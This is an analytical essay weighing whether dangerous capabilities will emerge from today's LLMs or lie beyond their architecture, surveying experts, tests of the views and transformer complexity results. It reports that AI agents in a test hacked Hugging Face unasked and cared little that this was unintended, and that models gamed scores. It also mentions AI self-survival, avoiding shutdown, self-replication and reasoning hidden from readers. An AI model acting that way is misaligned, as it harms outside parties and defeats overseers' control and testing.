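# Are dangerous AI capabilities a matter of time, or absent from current architectures?

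## The question, the terms and the main positions

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs will acquire dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause or enable large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks unaided or helping someone to make a biological weapon. Some expect continued development of today's methods to produce these capabilities (the matter-of-time view). Others think that today's architecture lacks them and that no amount of scaling (more data, bigger networks, more computing power) will supply them (the architectural-limit view).

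In 2024 both views were present in official documents. The University of Bath (2024) announced research, done with the Technical University of Darmstadt, by saying that LLMs cannot learn independently or acquire new skills and so "pose no existential threat to humanity". It described them as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in areas such as hacking or weapons biology at which the company would apply stronger safeguards. The companies wrote these policies mostly for models they did not yet have.

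The Bath announcement is narrower than its headline. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author of the study, said the team had tested the fear that bigger models would unpredictably acquire "hazardous abilities including reasoning and planning". The team concluded that more ordinary abilities (memory, skill with language and following examples in a prompt) could account for what the models did. "Safe" in this context means something close to "unlikely to surprise its makers". Even if the team is right, a model that picks up no skill without instruction can still be hazardous when someone instructs it, or after a developer has deliberately trained the skill in. Bath acknowledged the potential for misuse, such as fake news and fraud, and Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, added that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

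### How an LLM works

Nearly all LLMs use a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The network takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. A fixed number of layers then update these lists in sequence. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text draw on information from the positions before it. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

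Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts its billions or trillions of parameters to minimize the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$. Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next, so the quantity shrinks as the network gives the right token a higher probability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of LLMs, told Leah Hoffmann of *Communications of the ACM* that the result approximates human language use extremely well, though he disputes that it does more than that.

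A pretrained network continues documents, which is not very useful, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with good answers and on human ratings of its replies. They also use reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem, a checker scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to success. RL matters to this dispute because it rewards attempts for working rather than for imitating people, so the human examples in the training text no longer set an obvious upper bound on what the model can do.

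RL has also made models better at using a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model makes one pass through the same stack of layers for each token, so a longer chain means more computation on the problem. Finally, the harness is the ordinary software around the model. If the model writes a command, the harness executes it and adds the output to the text the model can see. An LLM that works towards a goal in such a loop is usually called an agent.

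Developers do not design an AI model's abilities part by part. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, compares developing AI to growing a plant rather than assembling a smartphone. She says developers run an optimisation process until something seems to work, and then test it to see what it does. A failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, since better prompts, tools or extra training might have brought it out. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for these efforts to bring out an ability.

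### Capability, propensity and harm

Lists of hazardous capabilities vary, but a few items recur: autonomous hacking, helping people make biological or chemical weapons they could not otherwise have made, self-replication, and automated AI research. Self-replication means that a system copies itself to other machines and keeps itself running there without permission. Automated AI research looks harmless by comparison, but it is included because it could bring all the others sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, emphasised it in September 2026, pointing out that AI now helps to train better AI (Brumfiel, 2026, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, NPR).

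What a system can do (its capability) differs from what it tends to do (its propensity), and both differ from the harm that results. A July 2026 incident involved all three. During a test, OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, which required capability. Nobody had asked them to do it, which is a matter of propensity. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, told Brumfiel that the agents understood they were solving the test in an unintended way and "just did not seem to care". The harm was a breach at one company, serious for that company but far from a catastrophe.

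Capability and harm can easily occur without each other. A model may have the knowledge to help with a pathogen but refuse every request for it, while a chatbot with no rare skill may give someone fatal advice. Much of the misunderstanding in this dispute comes from people answering a claim about capability with a fact about harm ("nothing terrible has happened"), or the reverse.

### Three meanings of "current architecture"

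In the strict sense, the architecture is the design of the network, in this case a transformer with a fixed number of layers. An architectural limit would be a limit on what such a network can compute, and changing the training data would not remove it.

Often, though, people use "architecture" to mean the network together with the way developers train it. In 2023 Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come near human intelligence, as quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). Their claim is about training, so it doesn't cover a transformer that learns from video or from the results of its own actions.

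In its loosest sense, "architecture" means the whole system, including the harness. The choice of definition can matter a great deal. Whether transformers can multiply, for example, depends on what else is counted as part of the system. A bare network asked for the product of two twenty-digit numbers in a single step will almost certainly get it wrong. It does much better if it is trained to write out the long multiplication, and giving it a calculator removes the problem.

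Hazards should be judged by the whole system, because a hospital that loses its records to an attack suffers the same harm whether or not the network needed a harness to carry it out. The narrower senses matter more for forecasting, because a hard limit in the network would constrain how far training and tools can keep compensating for it.

To avoid this confusion, Toner drops the question of whether scale is enough. Since OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018, developers have not only made models bigger but also changed the architecture, found new ways to gather and process data, and added reasoning and agents, while continuing in roughly the same direction. She therefore pictures technology as a branching tree and asks whether the present branch, which she calls generative pre-trained transformers, is a good one. It may continue to lead to progress, or researchers may have to go back a little way and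 take a neighbouring branch, or go back so far that they leave deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) altogether.

Toner lists arguments for and against the branch. In its favour, ten to fifteen years of progress have come from small and medium-sized improvements, including the transformer. Researchers inside the companies spend much of their time looking for new things to scale, and in May 2025 they thought they had several at an early stage, including training for reasoning and for acting as agents. Wide use also brings in data for training the next system. On the other side, some faults have persisted. Models make things up, fail to notice their own mistakes, and succeed impressively at tasks without succeeding reliably. They learn either in one large training run or from whatever is in front of them, with no good method in between, so a model does not get better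 at a job over six months as an employee would. The returns from more pretraining also seemed to be slowing.

Toner thinks none of this is settled. The faults also matter more for some hazards than for others. Unreliability makes an accountant useless, but it may not stop an attacker who can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. It is a bigger obstacle when errors are hard to trace. Someone who follows bad instructions for making a pathogen, for example, may never find out which step was wrong.

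### Five positions

**Continuing current AI development will lead to dangerous capabilities.** Amodei holds this view, as do Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two researchers who helped found deep learning. In 2023 all three signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay in which, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in* (2026), he called the pace of advance an existential threat and argued for a slowdown across the leading companies.

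Brookings traces the usual argument that dangerous capabilities are a matter of time to a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner argues that capabilities rise with data, parameters and computing power, that algorithms grow more efficient, and that chain of thought, reinforcement learning and tools "unhobble" abilities a model already partly has. Bengio connects capability to danger by arguing that a capable system pursuing a goal will work out subgoals, which may include controlling its surroundings and ensuring its own survival. The argument depends on capabilities continuing to improve until they become dangerous, which past gains cannot guarantee.

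**LLMs are a dead end and no threat.** LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton, but disagrees with them almost completely. He now runs AMI Labs, which pursues "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict what will happen in it. In a talk at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that LLMs have very limited abilities and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). He thinks only an AI above human level could bring the dangers Amodei names, and he does not expect one within three years.

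The argument depends heavily on that last premise, which is doubtful for some items on the list. Human criminals break into companies without superhuman intelligence, so a system well short of LeCun's bar could still be a dangerous hacker. Toner reports that LeCun also argues future systems will stay under control because people set their objectives and guardrails. That is a claim about propensity, and it would have to hold even if he were wrong about LLMs.

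**LLMs are limited, and dangerous for that reason.** Marcus shares LeCun's low opinion of LLMs but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Marcus (2025), in *LLMs: Dishonest, unpredictable and potentially dangerous*, argues that an LLM doesn't want anything and puts words together in context, but that those words can be instructions, which can kill once someone connects the model to systems that carry them out. Developers tell models not to help with biological weapons, but people get them to help anyway. He calls the use of LLMs as agents "an accident waiting to happen" and wants different architectures that obey. At the end of 2025, he still said that nobody can really align LLMs, that is, make them reliably do what people intend, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). By October 2026, he was warning on television that AI will lead to deaths and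 that self-regulation will not prevent them, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

*The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026), an opinion piece in Random Lengths News, makes a cruder version of this argument against Hinton's warnings. It says that fear of a superior intelligence overrates the machines.

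On this view, each new failure of an LLM is a reason for more worry. This reasoning works well for accidents but less well for weapons, because a model that gives bad advice about pathogens is not much help to a terrorist. Marcus worries that people could coax weapons advice out of a model, but that danger requires the model to be competent at something.

**LLMs will stall, and what replaces them will be worse.** Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes that LLMs will never become superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) includes LLMs with images and other data added, with RL, and with scaffolding (his word for the harness), which covers every meaning of "architecture" above. He says that he does not argue for this belief there. He does argue that a better algorithm exists, because the human brain runs one. Humans developed farming, computers and rockets with the same brain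 design that evolved on the savannah.

He guesses that training that algorithm to human level might take a single gaming graphics card, and that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence might take between zero and thirty person-years of work. He thinks the algorithm will probably arrive in five to twenty-five years. The brain is proof that some such algorithm is possible, but it doesn't settle whether LLMs can reach the same capabilities in a less elegant way. The low compute estimate is also a guess about how the brain computes.

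**Harm depends more on deployment than on capability.** In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They expect AI to have large effects but reject the idea that it is a separate species.

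Their scheme has three stages, which a review on the legal site Jotwell illustrates with law firms. Building a new LLM is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Most of what generative AI has achieved so far counts as invention. In slides on the same work, Narayanan stresses that there is a large gap between models and products, and that model tests can't show whether a product is useful. If AI has to go through the same stages to cause harm as to be useful, people get many chances to notice and intervene.

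One critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts the essay's points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption but still thinks it understates AI's impact. The Hugging Face break-in poses a more specific difficulty for the scheme, because it happened during a test, with no customers and no diffusion. A defender could fairly answer that a badly sealed test environment is itself a failure of deployment, and that better seals would have stopped the break-in. But this answer stretches "deployment" to cover everything that happens after training.

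### A limit that may not last

The two views in the title could both be true. LLMs might never acquire a particular dangerous capability, but it could still be a matter of time because architectures change. LeCun accepts that superhuman intelligence will probably emerge eventually, and he is trying to build the kind of system he thinks will lead to it. Alliancy ends its report by saying that his world models seem to be the ones to worry about.

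*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how long a change of architecture might take. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for something is about as long as the wait so far. The transformer is nine years old, so the expected wait for another advance of that size is about nine years. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, dated here to 2010, it is sixteen years. The essay also gives a one-in-four chance that the next advance comes within about three years in the first case and five in the second. These numbers fit a formula in which the chance of waiting more than $s$ further years, after $t$ years without a breakthrough, is $t/(t+s)$. That chance is three quarters when $s = t/3$, leaving a one-in-four chance of a breakthrough by then.

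This is weak evidence. The rule's only input is the date of the last breakthrough, so the answer depends on which breakthrough one chooses, and the rule does not guarantee that one more advance would be enough. Still, the evidence supports the essay's modest conclusion that "LLMs cannot do it" does not imply "not for decades".

A harder disagreement is over how much warning a new architecture would give. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Byrnes in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker version of any new method would come first, that developers would probably combine it with LLMs, and that it would pass through the human range of ability on large computing clusters long before it could run on a gaming graphics card. Byrnes answered that a brain-like system may do nothing impressive until it is nearly finished. The tests that developers now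 run on LLMs would probably detect the change while it was under way if Greenblatt is right, but if Byrnes is right, they could keep accurately showing what LLMs cannot do until shortly before a new kind of system could do it.

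## What each view predicts and what would tell them apart

As worded so far, both views are hard to prove wrong. "Continued development will produce hazardous capabilities" has no date, and "scaling cannot produce them" doesn't specify what counts as scaling. A testable version of either view has to name one capability and one kind of system. For self-replication, someone who thinks it is a matter of time could claim that by the end of 2028 an LLM in an ordinary harness will copy itself to rented machines, pay the bills and keep running for a month with no human help. Someone who believes in an architectural limit could claim that no transformer will ever do this, whatever its size or training. The choice of capability matters because the same person might accept that LLMs can hack, which the Hugging Face break-in makes hard to deny, and still doubt that one could keep itself running for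 a month without help.

Most published predictions are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do, rather than about hazards. The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* could turn out right even if AI systems that can hack are common by then.

### Five observations

| Observation | Expected if it is a matter of time | Expected if the architecture is the limit |
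|---|---|---|
| Returns to added compute | More computing power keeps bringing broad gains, whether developers spend it on pretraining, RL or longer chains of thought | Gains shrink steeply and show up more in test scores than in useful work |
| Transfer to unfamiliar tasks | Skills from games, code and simulations carry over to messy real tasks | Models fail soon after leaving the tasks they trained on, even on close neighbours |
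| Reliability on long tasks | Agents stay on course for hours, then weeks, and progress stops at no particular length | Agents lose their way once a task grows complex, and longer attempts help little |
| Progress where success is hard to check | Methods that worked for mathematics and code extend to strategy and research judgement | Progress stays mostly within work that a program can mark |
| Results with the harness removed | A new model does alone much of what an older one needed elaborate software to do | The ability vanishes with the software, because the software was supplying it |

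Much of this section comes from two essays from early 2025. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow and a fast path to AGI and lists signs that would tell them apart. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicts that LLMs will become useful tools but stop well short of AGI, though he expects some other approach to reach AGI and kill everyone.

Disappointing results from bigger models would not be enough to tell the views apart. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after roughly half a trillion dollars of investment. But in the fast scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, developers keep models the same size or shrink them, and spend the computing power on generating training data and running experiments. Someone who expects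 dangerous capabilities soon could therefore agree with Marcus about pure scaling.

A shortage of electricity could also stop progress without showing what the network could have learned. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling RL by as much again as developers already had would take five times the world's yearly electricity, for a modest gain. More efficient training would reduce the electricity needed.

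Transfer is a better test. Ruthenis thinks an LLM is competent only at problems whose solutions appear in its training data and at problems immediately around them. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but he thinks an LLM often can't. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raises the opposite possibility. She imagines that ten million rounds of video games might cut the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. She worries about transfer to surviving in the wild, making money and avoiding shutdown. Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, so they struggle to tell transfer from memorization.

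Cotra and Narayanan agree that agents are unreliable, so more examples of unreliable agents would not favour either view. They disagree about how agents will become reliable. Narayanan thinks it will most likely take a long time, with much of the learning happening inside real organisations. Cotra suspects that most of the unreliability comes from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own errors, and that reliability could improve across many tasks at once when models acquire them. A sudden improvement in reliability across unrelated jobs would favour her account.

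Tasks without clear right answers are hard to use as evidence, because the lack of clear answers makes them hard to score as well as hard to train on. A reader of a draft of *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* asked how anyone could know that OpenAI's reasoning models had failed to improve at such tasks if performance on them is hard to measure.

The sceptics disagree about the harness. Ruthenis says that increasingly contrived harnesses yield almost no improvement. He argues that if LLMs had any autonomy, AutoGPT, a crude agent of early 2023, would have brought it out. This inference is weak, since developers have trained later models specifically to act as agents. Marcus thinks the extra software does help. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he says that AI companies have quietly added symbolic methods, the explicit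 rules and logic found in ordinary programs, and cites Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as an example. An agent that works well with its harness but fails without it would be evidence for Marcus's view and against Ruthenis's.

### How far an observation should move anyone

An observation is evidence between two views only if it is more probable on one than on the other. Call the views $M$ (matter of time) and $L$ (architectural limit), and the observation $E$. Bayes' rule gives

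$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(L\mid E)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid L)}$$

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and thinks that an agent trained entirely in simulations has a 0.8 probability of running a real online shop for a month if $M$ is right, and 0.4 if $L$ is right. If the agent succeeds, the ratio is 2, so her odds become 2 to 1 in favour of $M$, and her confidence in $M$ rises from 50% to about 67%. With these invented numbers, a failure would move her further, to 3 to 1 in favour of $L$, because the ratio would be 0.2 to 0.6.

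A result that someone considers 90% likely on both views gives her no reason to favor either, however striking it looks. A lot of popular evidence is like this. For example, models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but people who expect dangerous AI within a few years expect such mistakes too.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) described in advance which funding rounds he would count as evidence of continued LLM progress. He expected the next rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tens to hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not LLMs kept improving much, so he would learn nothing from rounds of that size. He would count rounds of hundreds of billions to trillions as evidence, because he could not see investors paying that much without clear benefits.

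Ten similar results also provide far less than ten times as much evidence as one, because after a model does well on one mathematics test, both sides expect it to do well on the next.

### One success and many failures

If LLMs cannot do something, the probability of a genuine success is zero, so one such success refutes the claim that they can't. Each failure is much weaker evidence. Suppose someone who holds the matter-of-time view gives a capability a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. A year without it has probability 0.9 on her view and 1 on the architectural-limit view, which moves even odds only to 10 to 9 in favor of the limit. Ten such years in a row have probability $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, on her view, which moves the odds to nearly 3 to 1. This calculation requires her to commit to a yearly chance. If she says only that the capability will come eventually, she can treat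 each year without it as close to certain, and no number of them will count against her.

Reports of genuine innovation by LLMs can be mistaken. If there is a 5% chance of a mistaken report when LLMs lack the ability and a 50% chance of a report when they can acquire it, a single report moves even odds to 10 to 1 in favor of their being able to acquire it, which is strong but not final evidence. Ruthenis examines several reported innovations by AI models and finds that most of the credit given to the models was misplaced. In one case, the models had mostly gamed the score. In another, scientists chose a problem that they already knew contained an easy discovery, then picked the correct hypothesis from the model's list.

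Failures would be much stronger evidence of a limit if somebody could explain why success is impossible. Carlini compares LLMs to attempts to reach the moon with taller towers or a hot-air balloon. Both get higher, but physics explains why neither can get there. He knows of no comparable law for LLMs. Instead, he finds a series of lines that people, including him, thought LLMs could not cross. Around 2021 he was sure that training on next-token prediction could not produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs, and fairly certain that it could not produce an internal model of the world.

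He asks anyone who believes in a limit to write down now exactly what it is, and suggests some candidates. One is that LLMs cannot learn from a few examples, though OpenAI's o3 had already solved puzzles from fewer than four examples each, at great expense. Another is that a model cannot be better than its training data, though models trained on weak players' chess games have played better than any of those games. He finds it hardest to dismiss the claim that LLMs can't generate new knowledge. That claim is also the hardest to test, because so much new knowledge comes from applying old ideas to different problems.

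None of this rules out a limit. Carlini still believes that something fundamental will stop exponential growth in capability, though he says he has "no earthly idea what that limitation will be". He is also unsure who has the burden of proof. Normally, someone who promises a machine that can do anything has to show that it is possible, but once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, perhaps those who say it will fail over the next three should explain why.

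LLM progress could also plateau for reasons outside the technology. If it stalls for lack of money, that isn't evidence of an architectural limit. NASA's share of the US federal budget rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within five years and never recovered. Someone in the 1960s could have extrapolated to a moon base, and would have been wrong partly because funding fell.

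Carlini concludes that people should have wide error bars. In March 2025 he said that within three to five years LLMs might do most economically useful thinking better than experts, or might just be cheaper and somewhat better, and that neither would surprise him. He disclosed that he was about to join Anthropic. His conclusion seems right given his evidence, but neither outcome could prove him wrong. He partly addresses this with a bet, inviting sceptics to publish a set of simple tasks that they were confident no model could solve in the near future, then wait a year or two. He put the chance that the LLMs would win at about 70%.

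### What would change a sceptic's mind

Narayanan has been unusually direct about what evidence would count against his view. In his conversation with Cotra, he said that substantial generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis". When Cotra asked about an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell, he called that "super convincing" because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. A general-purpose assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would also change his view a lot. So would evidence that AI companies were letting their systems make broad decisions and move significant sums of money.

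As a small test, Narayanan plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and lets it go first, so he always wins. When he asked one model why he was so good at the game, it suggested that he must be skilled at reading robot minds. It had not accounted for the difference between moving at the same time and taking turns in a chat. His intuition is that better reasoning won't make up for this poor grasp of context, but he said that experimental evidence would shift his view.

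These answers, though, are about how fast AI can advance, not whether current architectures limit what it can eventually do. Narayanan claims that AI has to learn much of what it needs by working in the real world, which takes time. He could be right even if transformers can eventually learn everything on the list of hazards. He came closest to a claim about architecture when he said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make AI reliable. He was more cautious about self-replication than many who worry about AI, and said people should assume that every model is capable of it, partly as a precaution.

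### How to protect a claim from the evidence

Each side has ways to avoid admitting it was wrong. The best known is to redefine a capability after a system passes the test for it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that claims that AGI is here confuse benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which they say was always central to the idea. If older definitions of AGI did include this flexibility, they haven't redefined it. There are also good independent reasons to distrust benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists several, including that models may see the questions in training and that changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores sharply. But a sceptic who rejects a benchmark as invalid once a model passes it should also stop citing earlier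 failures on it.

A sceptic can also accept the success and credit it to a different architecture. If Claude Code counts as symbolic AI because its software contains rules, then nothing it does can count against Marcus's claim about pure LLMs. Ruthenis says the approach that finally works might be a "slight tweak to the LLM architecture", so a sceptic could credit even a system very similar to current LLMs to a new architecture. People who hold the matter-of-time view can do the reverse and describe every new invention as an extension of current architectures.

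People disagree even about past changes in architecture. In the comments on *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis cites the transformer as a discontinuous change in design. Other commenters reply that attention, its main ingredient, appeared three years earlier and already mattered in machine translation. If they can't agree on whether the transformer was a new architecture, they are unlikely to agree on whether its successor is one, even in hindsight.

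People who think dangerous capabilities are a matter of time usually defend that view after a missed forecast by postponing the date. This is sensible if they also become less confident in the view. A subtler defense is to say that the missing skills didn't matter. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* describes an argument from the AI 2027 report, a scenario of rapid progress, that LLMs need to keep improving only in the abilities that speed up AI research, since the others can catch up later. This may well be true, but it is useful as a prediction only if somebody lists the key abilities beforehand.

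Finally, a thesis can be so modest that almost no evidence would count against it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "a very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost tautological. They say its core is a general account of how AI and society affect each other, not a claim about any specific impact. A failed prediction about impact would therefore not refute that core, so the concrete answers Narayanan gave to Cotra are more useful than the thesis itself for telling the views apart.

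### What a fair test fixes in advance

To test the self-replication claim fairly, the two sides would first have to agree on what the system must do and why that stands for the hazard. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and it is easy to get wrong. Kearns found that one standard statistical method, applied to a large set of LLM benchmark results, tended to extract a "capability" that mostly reflected model size. A test with that flaw would show that bigger models score higher, which neither side disputes.

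They would then have to specify the type of network, the kinds of training, and the tools and rules that the harness may contain, in enough detail to prevent a later argument about architecture. They would also have to set the budget, the number of attempts, how much help people may give, and how many failed attempts count as failing the test. The test needs a date, and someone neutral should judge whether the system cheated or had seen the answer. Each side should also write down how probable it thinks success is, so that the loser can't later claim to have expected the result.

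The hardest choice is how difficult to make the test. One commenter under *A Bear Case* complained that the achievements that would change Ruthenis's mind were practically AGI already, with no intermediate steps. Another defended him, arguing that people once wrongly thought chess and the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) required general intelligence, so an easier test might mean nothing. The defender also acknowledged that, with such a difficult test, nobody may be able to tell that AGI is close until the last moment. This drawback is more serious for a hazardous capability, because the achievement that settles the argument could be the harm itself.

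## Mathematical and structural arguments for a ceiling

Carlini knew of no law that would stop LLMs, but computer scientists have proposed several candidates. Some are theorems about what a transformer can compute or why a language model must sometimes be wrong. Others are arguments, mostly LeCun's, that the way an LLM produces text lacks something essential.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

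Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on transformers that have a fixed number of layers and answer immediately, with no chain of thought. They assumed that, for an input of $n$ tokens, the network stores its numbers with about $\log n$ bits of precision, which is enough to record a position in the text but not to pack a long text into one number. Any problem that such a transformer solves exactly, for inputs of every length, belongs to a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

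The TC in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ stands for "threshold circuit". A circuit is a network of simple gates, and a threshold gate checks whether the number of its inputs that are 1 reaches a set value. A problem is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if circuits of these gates can solve it within two limits. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length $n$, and the depth (the longest path from an input to the output) may not grow with $n$.

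Transformers fit this description because their designers built them to work in parallel. A layer updates every position in the text at once, largely by taking weighted averages, and threshold gates can compute an average in a few stages. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual proof, which replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and then joins the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit is also fixed.

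Some problems that look easy probably lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. One example is working out where a ball hidden under one of five cups ends up after a long list of swaps. A person can follow the swaps one by one, but a circuit of constant depth has to reach the answer in the same small number of stages whether the list has ten swaps or ten million, and most complexity theorists think it can't. Merrill and Sabharwal's own examples include solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, and a general form of AI planning.

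The conclusion is only probable because nobody has proved that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{P}$, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of $n$. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. Using more precise arithmetic doesn't seem to avoid the bound, since *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends it to levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

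Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallel computation makes it affordable to train a network on trillions of tokens, so if they are right, a successor that avoids these limits might have to be less parallel and therefore more expensive to train.

They also state the limits of the result. It holds for large enough $n$, so a transformer may still solve small cases of a hard problem. The basic result is about exact solutions, although it often extends to approximate ones. It does not apply when the model can read its own earlier output, as chatbots and agents do.

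### What a chain of thought adds

With a chain of thought, a model can easily track the ball under the cups. It writes down the ball's position after each swap, so each pass through the network only has to combine one known position with one swap. A list of $n$ swaps takes about $n$ extra tokens.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) generalised this to any computation. The paper's transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer generates one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way the head moved, so the generated text takes the place of the tape. To identify the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get the head's position, finds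 the last time the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote.

So a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing $t$ tokens. Conversely, in roughly $t^2+n^2$ steps, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes $t$ tokens. Transformers with chains of polynomial length (bounded by a fixed power of $n$) can therefore solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$. A chain whose length grows only with $\log n$ adds little computational power.

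Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, showed that there is no length at which the gains stop. If $\mathsf{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of problems solvable with about $r(n)$ reasoning steps, where $r(n)$ is at least $n$, then for any $\varepsilon>0$

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}).$$

Raising the number of allowed steps to even a slightly higher power makes some previously unsolvable problems solvable. This also limits LLMs, because some problems will always require slightly more tokens than a model's fixed budget allows.

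None of this shows that real models can solve every problem in $\mathsf{P}$. The constructions assume an idealised form of attention and a modified way of rescaling the numbers between layers. More importantly, they prove only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking these theorems to trained models a central challenge for the field. Long inputs can also make the reasoning impractically long. On an input of 1,000 tokens, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps needs a million tokens of reasoning, and one that takes $n^3$ steps needs a billion.

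Researchers have also built looped transformers, which gain depth without writing text by sending the data through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), recent theory suggests that, for computations without randomness, looping can do at least as much as a written chain of thought in the same number of rounds. Looping would be a small change to the architecture, and it would hide the reasoning from human readers.

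The one-pass theorem is therefore a real architectural limit, but it applies to a kind of system that hardly anyone worried about hazards has in mind. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) complained that LLMs perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output, which is true for each token. In an interview from the same year, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he acknowledged that total computation is proportional to the number of tokens the model produces. He took this as a sign of primitive reasoning, because people spend longer on harder questions. Developers have since trained models to do much the same by writing longer chains of reasoning.

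### Errors that multiply

LeCun's best-known argument is about reliability. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

On his slide, LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". At New York University in September 2025, he repeated that auto-regressive LLMs are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

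If each step in a task has an independent 1% chance of error, 100 steps all succeed 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps all succeed about once in 23,000 tries. But if the system catches and repairs 99% of its errors, only one step in 10,000 is left with an error, and 1,000 steps all succeed 90% of the time.

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
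| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

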